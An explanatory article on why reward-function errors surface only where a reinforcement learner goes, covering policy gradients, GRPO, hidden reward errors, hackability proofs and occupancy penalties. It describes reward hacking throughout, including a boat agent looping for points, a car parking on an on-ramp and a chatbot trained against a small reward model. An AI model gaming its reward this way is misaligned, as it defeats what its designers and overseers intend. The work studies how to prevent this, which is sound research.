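# Why errors in a reward function appear only where a reinforcement learner goes

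## How a reinforcement learner produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program tries something, a scoring rule called the reward function returns a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Engineers have used this method to train systems that play games, steer robots and, more recently, write code and solve mathematics problems. People write the reward function by hand or train it on human judgements, so it can contain mistakes, and training will then push the program towards behaviour that nobody wanted. But a mistake can only have this effect once the program has done something that the reward function scores wrongly, because the training data come mostly from the program's own behaviour.

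### Policy, environment, rollout, reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which an agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation, until the task ends. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is now usually a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical parameters. The environment consists of the task, the world or software in which the agent attempts it, and the code that scores the attempt. One complete attempt is called a rollout, episode or trajectory. Because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, two rollouts from the same starting point can go quite differently, and training relies on those differences.

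These terms carry over to language models with little change. The situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the rollout is the finished answer. The reward often comes only at the end, when a checker or another model scores the whole answer.

### A dataset that moves

Most machine learning is supervised. To train an image classifier, for example, someone first collects photographs and labels each one. The classifier learns from the same photographs however well it performs. Any wrong labels are already in the dataset, so people can check for them before training starts.

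*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a reinforcement learner generates its own training examples through interaction. The algorithm therefore influences the examples it will learn from next, which can lead to cycles or leave it stuck with a mediocre strategy. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) separates two effects. The distribution of the data shifts whenever the policy changes, and the samples collected so far affect the probability of later samples.

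*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning. In supervised learning, the distribution of samples stays fixed while the loss on them changes as training tries different predictors, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed and the distribution of samples changes with each policy tried.

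This makes it harder to check a system by collecting a lot of data. If the policy never changes, the average reward over $n$ episodes approaches its expected value at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a big enough sample gives an accurate estimate. Wang and colleagues show that this guarantee no longer holds once training has fitted the policy to those same episodes, because the distribution then depends on the sample. One fix is to require a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once, but the bound loosens as the number of candidates grows, and in most applications that number is not finite. A million rollouts from an early policy, though good evidence about that policy, are weaker evidence about the one that training produces a month later.

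A reinforcement learner "chooses" its data in a statistical sense. Its policy's probabilities determine which situations are likely to turn up in the next batch, much as the weighting of a die determines which numbers are likely to turn up. This involves no plan or intention, and even an untrained network with random parameters chooses its data this way.

Reinforcement learning methods differ in how much the current policy determines the training data. Murphy distinguishes on-policy methods, where the current policy must select the actions, from off-policy methods, which can also learn from actions selected by another policy or a human demonstrator. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log, so it resembles supervised learning in this respect. What follows mostly concerns on-policy methods, including the language-model method described below.

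### The policy gradient

How does a batch of scored rollouts change the policy? Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\tau$ for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy produces it. Training tries to increase the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The parameters appear in $p_\theta(\tau)$ and nowhere else. A given rollout earns the same score whichever policy produced it, so the only way to raise $J$ is to move probability towards rollouts with higher scores. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters does this fastest. Since the gradient of $p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log p_\theta$, one can write it as an average over the policy's own rollouts:

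$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a rollout is a long product. Some factors belong to the policy (how probable was this action in this situation?) and the rest belong to the environment (how probable was this next situation, given the action?). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) draws attention to this: the gradient does not depend on the dynamics of the environment, so the learner needs no model of how the world works. What remains is the policy gradient,

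$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$.

The learner runs its policy and records the action it takes in each situation. For each recorded action, it finds the parameter change that would make that action more probable in that situation. It then multiplies this change by the reward of the rollout and averages over everything recorded.

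Murphy gives a more general form in which other weights can replace $R(\tau)$. A common choice is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average result from the same situation. When raw rewards are all positive, they push up the probability of every recorded action, by more for better ones. Subtracting a baseline such as that average makes below-average actions less probable and the estimates less noisy.

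### The reward function as a black box

Nobody can sum over all possible rollouts, so in practice the training procedure draws $N$ of them and averages:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

This estimate uses only $N$ numbers from the reward function, one for each rollout in the batch. The formula doesn't include any derivative of $R$ or use its internal workings. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) calls the reward function a black box because it supplies no gradient information.

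Conveniently, the same update works whether the reward comes from a game's scoreboard, a suite of software tests or a person choosing the better of two answers. But a reward gives the learner much less information than a label does. When a supervised learner sees a photograph labelled "cat", it learns both the right answer and that "dog" was wrong. A reinforcement learner that receives 5 points for turning left, however, learns nothing about what turning right would have earned, which might have been 50.

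Behaviour that does not occur in the batch can still become more or less probable. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of some actions lowers that of others. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update in one kitchen may change what the robot does in every kitchen. But these changes are side effects of scores for other behaviour. The reward function has not scored the unsampled behaviour itself, either correctly or incorrectly.

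### Scoring several answers to one prompt

For language models, much current training uses a version of this idea called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without it and compares answers to the same question with one another. One round goes as follows:

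1. Draw a batch of questions and freeze a copy of the current policy.
2. Sample a group of answers to each question from that copy. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.
3. Score every answer. DeepSeekMath used a reward model, that is, a model trained to predict how good an answer is.
4. Within each group, subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
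5. Make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, then return to the first step with the new policy.

For answer $i$ with score $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and when the score comes only at the end, all tokens in the answer share it. A brilliant step in a failed answer gets the same downward push as the blunder that ruined it. Two brakes keep a single batch from moving the policy too far. The objective gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference model.

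Normalising rewards within a group gives each correct answer more weight when correct answers are rarer, provided the group contains at least one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) uses a rule-based checker that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65.

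If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the answers do not change the policy. *RePO* (2025) notes that advantages can be zero when a question is too hard or too easy for the current policy. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why *ReMaRL* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. A correct answer has no effect if the policy did not produce it.

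DeepSeekMath's experiments with GRPO updated the policy once after each round of sampling, so the training data always came from the current policy. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek later used GRPO for its reasoning model R1-Zero. The method was still in use in 2026, for example in the document-parsing system of the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026).

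### The occupancy distribution

It helps to have a name for the thing that moves when the policy changes. The occupancy distribution, written $d^{\pi}$, records how often policy $\pi$ visits each pair of situation and action. If every episode has $T$ steps, then

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid \pi)$$

which is the share of all steps, in the long run, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Wang and colleagues work with a close relative, the distribution over whole episodes that a policy induces. The occupancy distribution is what remains of it when one counts single steps and ignores their order.

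The expected reward of a policy then takes a simple form:

$$J(\pi)=T\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Each entry of the reward function counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches the situation it covers. An entry can be badly wrong and contribute almost nothing to the sum because the policy almost never reaches that situation. This is a hidden reward error, the subject of the next section. No one can write out $d^{\pi}$ in full for a real system, since a language model alone has more possible situations than any table could hold. Developers have only a log of rollouts, which is a sample from $d^{\pi}$.

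### Proxy reward, true reward and a boat race

So far $R$ has stood for whatever number training uses, which is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that would fully express what the designers want. It is usually not available during training, since otherwise they would train on it. The reward error for a given situation and action is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

The distinction also matters when a fixed rule does the scoring instead of a learned model, because a rule is still a proxy. It measures what its author thought to check, and it agrees with the true reward only on outputs where that check is good enough. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* claims that because a program can verify every reward, the advantage reflects real task quality and not a learned proxy. This is partly right, since a fixed rule doesn't have the blind spots of a trained network.

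An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward but low true reward, and reward hacking is using an exploit to gain reward. Some writers call reward hacking "specification gaming"; the two terms are synonyms here.

The best-known example is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained the agent on CoastRunners, a game in which players are supposed to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing and put the game into an internal benchmark. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its loop so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other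 boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The scoring rule stayed the same throughout. OpenAI remarks that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so even a large dataset of human races would probably have contained very few laps of the lagoon, and the score would have looked like a decent measure of racing. The reward error was large in the lagoon, where human players would almost never go but the trained agent spent most of its time. OpenAI does not report how the boat first got into the lagoon or how long the habit took to spread, which are the interesting questions about its training.

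### A cleaning robot with a stuck sensor

In a hypothetical example, a robot cleans a building, and at the end of each episode the environment awards points based on readings from dirt sensors. In an ordinary episode the robot cleans properly and earns 5 points, which is the correct reward. In one room the sensor is stuck, and an episode that ends there earns 20 points even though the robot has cleaned nothing. The designers do not know that the sensor is stuck.

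| How the episode goes | Share under the initial policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning | 9,999 in 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Ends in the room with the stuck sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0 |

The exploit is to go to that room and stop there. We call the share of episodes that end in the exploit $p$. The initial policy enters the room occasionally, by chance, and has $p = 0.0001$.

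## When a reward error is hidden and when it can be seen

The stuck sensor barely changes the robot's average score under the initial policy. A short calculation gives the effect of a reward error under any policy.

### The gap between proxy and true reward

Write $R^{*}$ for the true reward and $e(s,a)=R(s,a)-R^{*}(s,a)$ for the reward error. The formula that expresses $J(\pi)$ through the occupancy distribution holds for any reward function, so it also gives $J^{*}(\pi)$, the policy's expected true reward. Subtracting one expression from the other and dividing by $T$ gives

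$$\frac{J(\pi)-J^{*}(\pi)}{T}=\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The left side is the per-step gap between the policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward. The right side is the reward error averaged over the occupancy distribution. If the policy never takes action $a$ in situation $s$, then $d^{\pi}(s,a)=0$, and an error of any size at that point adds nothing to the gap.

For the robot, we can treat a whole episode as one step, so $T=1$. The error is zero in an ordinary episode and 20 in an episode that ends in the room with the stuck sensor. The gap is $20\times 0.0001=0.002$ points, against an average of about 5. Even a designer who could measure the true reward of every episode would find that the two averages differ by only about 0.04 percent.

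Whether a reward error is hidden depends on the policy. In OpenAI's boat race, the reward error at the lagoon was hidden under the human players' policies but not under the trained agent's.

A small gap can also come from errors that cancel. Suppose the sensors give 2 points too many in half the rooms and 2 too few in the other half. A robot that visits all rooms equally often has a gap of zero, but training will still push it towards the rooms that give too many points. Averaging the absolute error $|e|$ is therefore safer, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this average to measure how misaligned a policy is. In the stuck sensor example, no errors cancel, so the average absolute error is also 0.002.

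### From an old policy to a new one

Training soon replaces the policy $\pi$ with another, $\pi'$. What does a small average error under the old policy guarantee about the new one? Multiplying and dividing by the old visiting frequencies gives a bound:

$$\Big|\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi'}e\Big|\;\le\;\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}\,\frac{d^{\pi'}}{d^{\pi}}\,|e|\;\le\;\Big(\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}\Big)\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}|e|$$

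The new policy's gap is at most the old policy's average absolute error times the largest ratio of new to old visiting frequencies. A robot that goes to the room with the stuck sensor in every episode visits it 10,000 times as often as the initial policy did, so the bound is $10{,}000\times 0.002=20$ points. The actual gap is also 20, since this robot scores 20 and cleans nothing. The bound is usually looser because, outside of exploits like this one, the behaviour that has grown most in frequency need not be the one that the reward function scores wrongly.

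If the new policy visits a point that the old policy never visited, the ratio has zero in its denominator and there is no bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the same ratio in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and reach the same limit. Data from a reference policy don't constrain the true reward at points the policy never visits, so the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there.

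Language models give almost every token some probability, so their probability ratios are rarely infinite, but they can still be enormous. If training doubles the probability of each token in a 50-token answer, the whole answer becomes $2^{50}$ times as probable, or about a million billion times. Multiplying even a tiny average error by that number gives a bound too large to be useful.

### What it takes for an error to surface

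A reward error becomes a known problem only when three conditions are met, each of which can fail separately: the policy reaches the error, the reward there is high enough for training to reinforce the behaviour, and somebody with a better measure than the proxy notices.

The gap formula describes the condition that the robot reaches the error, but reaching it is not enough for the robot to learn to exploit it. Suppose the stuck sensor gave 3 points instead of 20. The reward error would still be positive, since the true reward is 0, but 3 is below the robot's average of 5, and an update with a baseline makes below-average behaviour rarer. The robot would occasionally enter the room by accident, and training would teach it to stay out.

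*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful cases above that threshold. If a bad output receives more proxy reward than the output with the highest true reward, maximizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking. If the bad output receives more than the policy's current average but less than the best output, it can still slow training, because the policy stalls near it. A sensor that gave 8 points would have this effect on a robot that averages 5 and could learn to get 12 by cleaning thoroughly. Once the robot's average rose past 8, it would no longer be drawn to the room. Because the threshold moves during training, an error that attracts the policy early in training may repel it later.

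A reward function can also give good behaviour too little reward. If a sensor always reads "dirty", perfect cleaning in its room gets no reward, so the robot learns to avoid the room and produces less evidence of the error as training goes on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider such cases much less worrying when the good behaviour is complex, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it anyway. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They do worry about simple behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which can appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy. The true reward then falls as optimization continues.

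A training log records the exploit as an episode that earned 20 points, so it looks the same there as superb cleaning. To notice the exploit, somebody has to look at the floor, watch a video of the boat, or apply a second score that the policy has not been trained on. The second score may have errors too. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a language model against a small reward model and judged it with a much larger one, which stood in for the true reward. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that with enough optimization a policy could hack that model too.

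### Other ways for a score to mislead

Some reward errors go unnoticed because nobody measures them, even though they occur in situations the policy already visits. In one simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the policy gives insulin to a virtual diabetes patient. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Every policy encounters this error at nearly every dose, so further exploration would not help detect it. Detecting it requires scoring the situations already in the log by the patient's health, rather than reaching new situations as a hidden error would require.

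Random noise is different again. If a working sensor reads up to 3 points too high or too low by chance, single episodes get the wrong score, but the errors average out over repeated visits. Noise makes the policy gradient less precise and so slows learning, without making any behaviour look better on average than it is. The stuck sensor pays 20 every time. (Noise in human labels can turn into a fixed error once a reward model has learned from it.)

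People most often confuse hidden reward errors with goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent, in a new setting, keeps its abilities and pursues something other than what was rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and everything else earns 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When coins were later placed at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

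The reward function in CoinRun has no error, since it rewards collecting coins and that is what the designers wanted. The training data lacked any level in which "go to the coin" and "go right" were different instructions. Hidden reward errors also arise from a lack of coverage, so the two problems are easy to confuse, but they respond in opposite ways to more training in the missing situations. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin far more reliably, because the reward function corrected them. If the cleaning robot is sent more often to the room with the stuck sensor, the reward function will make its behavior worse. The proxy score also helps tell the two problems apart. In goal misgeneralization it drops in the new setting, so anyone who records it can see the failure, whereas an exploit raises it.

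### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting reward errors to appear late in training has four premises:

1. The reward function contains errors that can make a worse policy score higher than a better one.
2. The training data contain evidence of an error only where the policy has been.
3. Developers have no other way to find the error.
4. Training moves the policy to places that earlier data hardly covered.

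If all four conditions hold, developers cannot know of such an error until the policy reaches it, and having seen none before then is only weak evidence that none exists.

The premise about training data follows from the gap formula, at least for on-policy methods. A developer can add data from elsewhere, such as human demonstrations, but this data has gaps too, as in the boat race.

Developers can find some reward errors by reading the reward function, without running the learner. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 point for each room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks these two options in the wrong order, and a reader can see this in a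 minute.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, find a less obvious flaw by calculation. In their three-state environment, an agent waits a long time in a start state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a large reward $M$, and returns to the start. The proxy is correct except that it gives $M/20$ for the intermediate state, as if a step towards the goal were worth something in itself. If $M$ is 100 and the wait lasts about 100 steps, an agent that keeps returning to the goal averages about 1 point per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state gets 5 proxy points per step, but its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get. The first agent visits the intermediate state once in about 102 steps, so the 6-point error there adds only about 0.06 to the average gap between its proxy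 and true rewards. For the second agent, the gap is the full 6 points. Marklund and colleagues also show that a common way of learning rewards from human choices produces this kind of error, because people choose things for what they lead to as well as for their own sake.

In both examples the analyst knows the true reward and can survey the whole environment. The attic robot has only eight possible policies. Someone who reviews the code of a real training environment has neither advantage, and a code review would miss the stuck sensor because the fault is in the hardware. A technician who tested every sensor would find the fault before the robot encountered it. Finding an error before the learner visits it therefore requires information about unvisited situations, which the training data do not supply.

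### Could a reward be written so that no error matters?

Some reward errors are harmless. A proxy that is always exactly twice the true reward is wrong wherever the true reward isn't zero, but it still ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues asked when it is possible to write a proxy whose errors are all harmless.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a pair of reward functions, a proxy and a true reward, hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable pair is uninteresting if the two functions rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent, or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it trivial and useless for training.

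If the proxy rewards the attic robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is hackable when the robot can act at random. It would be a third kind of unhackable pair if the robot could only clean a room or leave it. No change of plan would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward, because skipping the kitchen loses at most one point of true reward, and any plan with a higher proxy value gains at least one point from the other rooms. With random policies, this no longer holds. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has a value of 0.5 on both scores, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

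Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies that may choose at random, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. The proof is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an episode and stick with the result:

- Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both.
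- Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the value of $\pi_\lambda$ rises steadily by both measures.
- Take any policy $\pi$. By the proxy it has the same value as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$, and by the true reward it has the same value as some mixture $\pi_\beta$.
- If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than $\pi$ by one measure and worse by the other, which makes the pair hackable. So $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

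The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It also applies to the policies that training produces, since a language model samples its tokens and training changes its probabilities by small amounts.

The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies. A useful proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward always exists, provided the policies' visiting frequencies do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues required only that two policies on the list have different visiting frequencies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. A list of two policies shows why the weaker condition is not enough. Any non-trivial proxy ranks one policy above the other, and if the true reward does so too, the proxy either agrees with it completely or reverses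 it. The finite case is of little help in practice, because nobody trains a neural network by choosing from a short list of policies.

Any proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward is almost mathematically certain to contain errors of the harmful kind. But this claim is weaker than it sounds, because a proxy and a true reward count as hackable if the proxy ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the margin is tiny and training would never move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The practical risk depends on whether training reaches the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization.

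### Proxies that are good near a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for some behaviour they have in mind. They fix a reference policy, which might imitate human drivers or be a language model before reinforcement learning. They then call $R$ a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards can still differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely or never goes, so a correlated proxy can contain hidden errors. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw and colleagues'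 definition, a robot that used the stuck sensor in a tenth of its episodes and cleaned much better in the rest would not count as hacking.

A proxy can be dangerous even when it correlates very highly with the true reward. Suppose half of the cleaning robot's ordinary episodes correctly earn 3 points and half correctly earn 7. If the robot encounters the stuck sensor in 1 episode out of 10,000, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.995. The policy that maximizes the proxy still goes straight to the stuck sensor and earns a true reward of 0.

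The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to charge the policy for changing its occupancy distribution. Training maximizes

$$\text{average proxy reward}\;-\;\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\left(\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right),\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. (Their version of the occupancy distribution gives later steps less weight.) The quantity $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is zero when the two policies visit everything equally often and grows with the ratio of new to old visiting frequencies. They prove that if a policy scores higher on this penalized objective than the reference policy does, its true reward is higher as well. The proof covers only policies that stay where the reference policy sometimes goes.

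In the robot example, $\lambda$ is about 0.2. A policy that always ends in the room with the stuck sensor has a $\chi^2$ of 9,999, whose square root is about 100, so its penalty is 20 points, which cancels everything it gained from the exploit. A policy that turns all its ordinary episodes into 7-point episodes has a $\chi^2$ of about 1. It gains 2 points and its penalty is only 0.2, so it keeps most of the improvement.

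To compute the penalty in a large environment, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's behaviour, and use its output to estimate the ratio of frequencies. They tested the method in five environments:

- In traffic control, the policy steers some cars where an on-ramp joins a highway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is short commuting times.
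- In pandemic control, it sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, it doses insulin for the virtual patient described above.
- In the chatbot environment, it is a language model trained against the small reward model.
- In a small grid world, it waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

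In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone drove the true reward far below the reference policy's level. The trained policies usually ended up in situations that had high proxy reward but low true reward and that the reference policy was very unlikely to reach. In the traffic simulator, a controlled car parked permanently on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. This kept the highway traffic fast, but the cars behind the parked car never arrived.

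The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. An action penalty, the more common method, penalizes the policy for changes in its action probabilities rather than in its visiting frequencies.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
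|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These results support the premise that training moves a policy towards hidden errors, but they do not show how often this happens. Three of the simulators came from earlier work on reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied.

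In the glucose results, the choice of penalty matters because a policy can give slightly less insulin at each dose and stay close to the reference policy in its action probabilities, while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that none of the usual family of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its actions do not affect which prompt it gets. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

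The form of the penalty also matters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice for language models, grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. A ratio of 10,000 counts as about 9 in the KL divergence but as 10,000 in $\chi^2$. In the chatbot experiment, one of the five runs with the best KL penalty ended in reward hacking, while none of the runs with the best $\chi^2$ penalty did.

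### The cost of staying on known ground

The formula for $\lambda$ requires the correlation with the true reward, which a developer usually cannot calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, so their table shows how well the method works when the true reward is available for choosing $\lambda$. The results are sensitive to this choice. In the traffic simulator, the best coefficient for the occupancy penalty gave a median of −1.15. With half that coefficient the median was still −1.35, but the results varied widely between runs, and with a quarter of it the median fell to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.

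Liu and colleagues criticize the method on different grounds. It takes one proxy as given and offers only a weak guarantee if the true reward is the worst one compatible with the correlation. They train the policy against that worst-case reward and report better worst-case results than the occupancy penalty in several environments. However, their objective still contains a $\chi^2$ penalty, and their guarantee also excludes policies that go where the reference policy never went.

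Such penalties also discourage good behaviour that is new. Suppose the cleaning robot had an excellent method that truly earned 20 points and that the initial policy used in 1 episode out of 10,000. The coefficient would still be about 0.2, because it depends on the stuck sensor's error, and a policy that always used this method would be penalized 20 points, the same as one that always used the exploit. If the reference policy never used the method, the guarantee would not cover it. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also prove that in some environments the penalized objective cannot rise above the reference level, even though a better policy exists within the behaviour the reference policy already covers.

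How much improvement is lost by keeping the learner close to the reference policy depends on how good that policy is. In the traffic and glucose simulators, training with the best occupancy penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In pandemic control, where the reference policy imitated hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used, it achieved about 21 percent.

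## How a policy reaches an exploit for the first time

Without a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour, the cleaning robot can learn to end every episode in the room with the stuck sensor. But training does not reinforce this behaviour until an episode has ended there by chance.

### Waiting for a rare episode

Suppose each rollout has an independent probability $p$ of reaching the exploit, and each update uses $B$ rollouts. All of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^B$, so

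$$P(\text{at least one visit in an update})=1-(1-p)^B$$

The robot starts with a probability $p=0.0001$ of reaching the exploit in each episode. With 500 episodes per update, the chance of at least one visit during an update is about 4.9 percent, so the average wait is 1/0.049, or roughly 20 updates. If $p$ were one in a million, the average wait would be about 2,000 updates.

| $p$ | Chance of a visit in one update | Average wait | Updates needed for a 95 percent chance |
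|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 2.5 updates | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 20 updates | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 200 updates | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 updates | 6,000 |

The wait varies a lot between training runs. At the robot's initial $p$, half of runs would reach the exploit within 14 updates, but one in twenty would still not have reached it after 60. A larger batch reduces the number of updates needed but not the number of episodes, which averages about 10,000 for the robot whether the batch size is 50 or 500.

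The calculation holds $p$ fixed, although training changes the policy at every update. Before the first visit, $p$ changes only as a side effect of training on other behaviour. Suppose the robot learns efficient routes that bypass the room, and $p$ shrinks by 5 percent with each update. The expected number of visits is 0.05 in the first update and only $0.05/0.05=1$ over the whole run, however long it is. The robot then has a 37 percent chance of never finding the stuck sensor. If learning to clean instead takes the robot into more rooms, $p$ rises.

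### Exploits that take several steps

When an exploit needs several unlikely actions in a row, its probability is the product of their separate probabilities, each given the actions before it. If the robot had to make six particular turns, each with a probability of 0.1, it would complete the route once in a million episodes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the same effect, called the "Multiplicative Barrier", in mathematical reasoning, where the probability of a correct solution falls exponentially as the chain of steps gets longer.

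The product also rises quickly when the steps become more probable. Suppose ordinary training raises the probability of each of the six turns from 10 to 30 percent, because the same turns lead to dirty rooms. The route becomes $3^6=729$ times as probable, and the average wait drops from 2,000 updates to about 3. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning makes new reasoning paths reachable in this way, by improving existing skills on problems the model can already solve. The argument applies to bad paths as well as good ones, so ordinary training can also make an exploit reachable.

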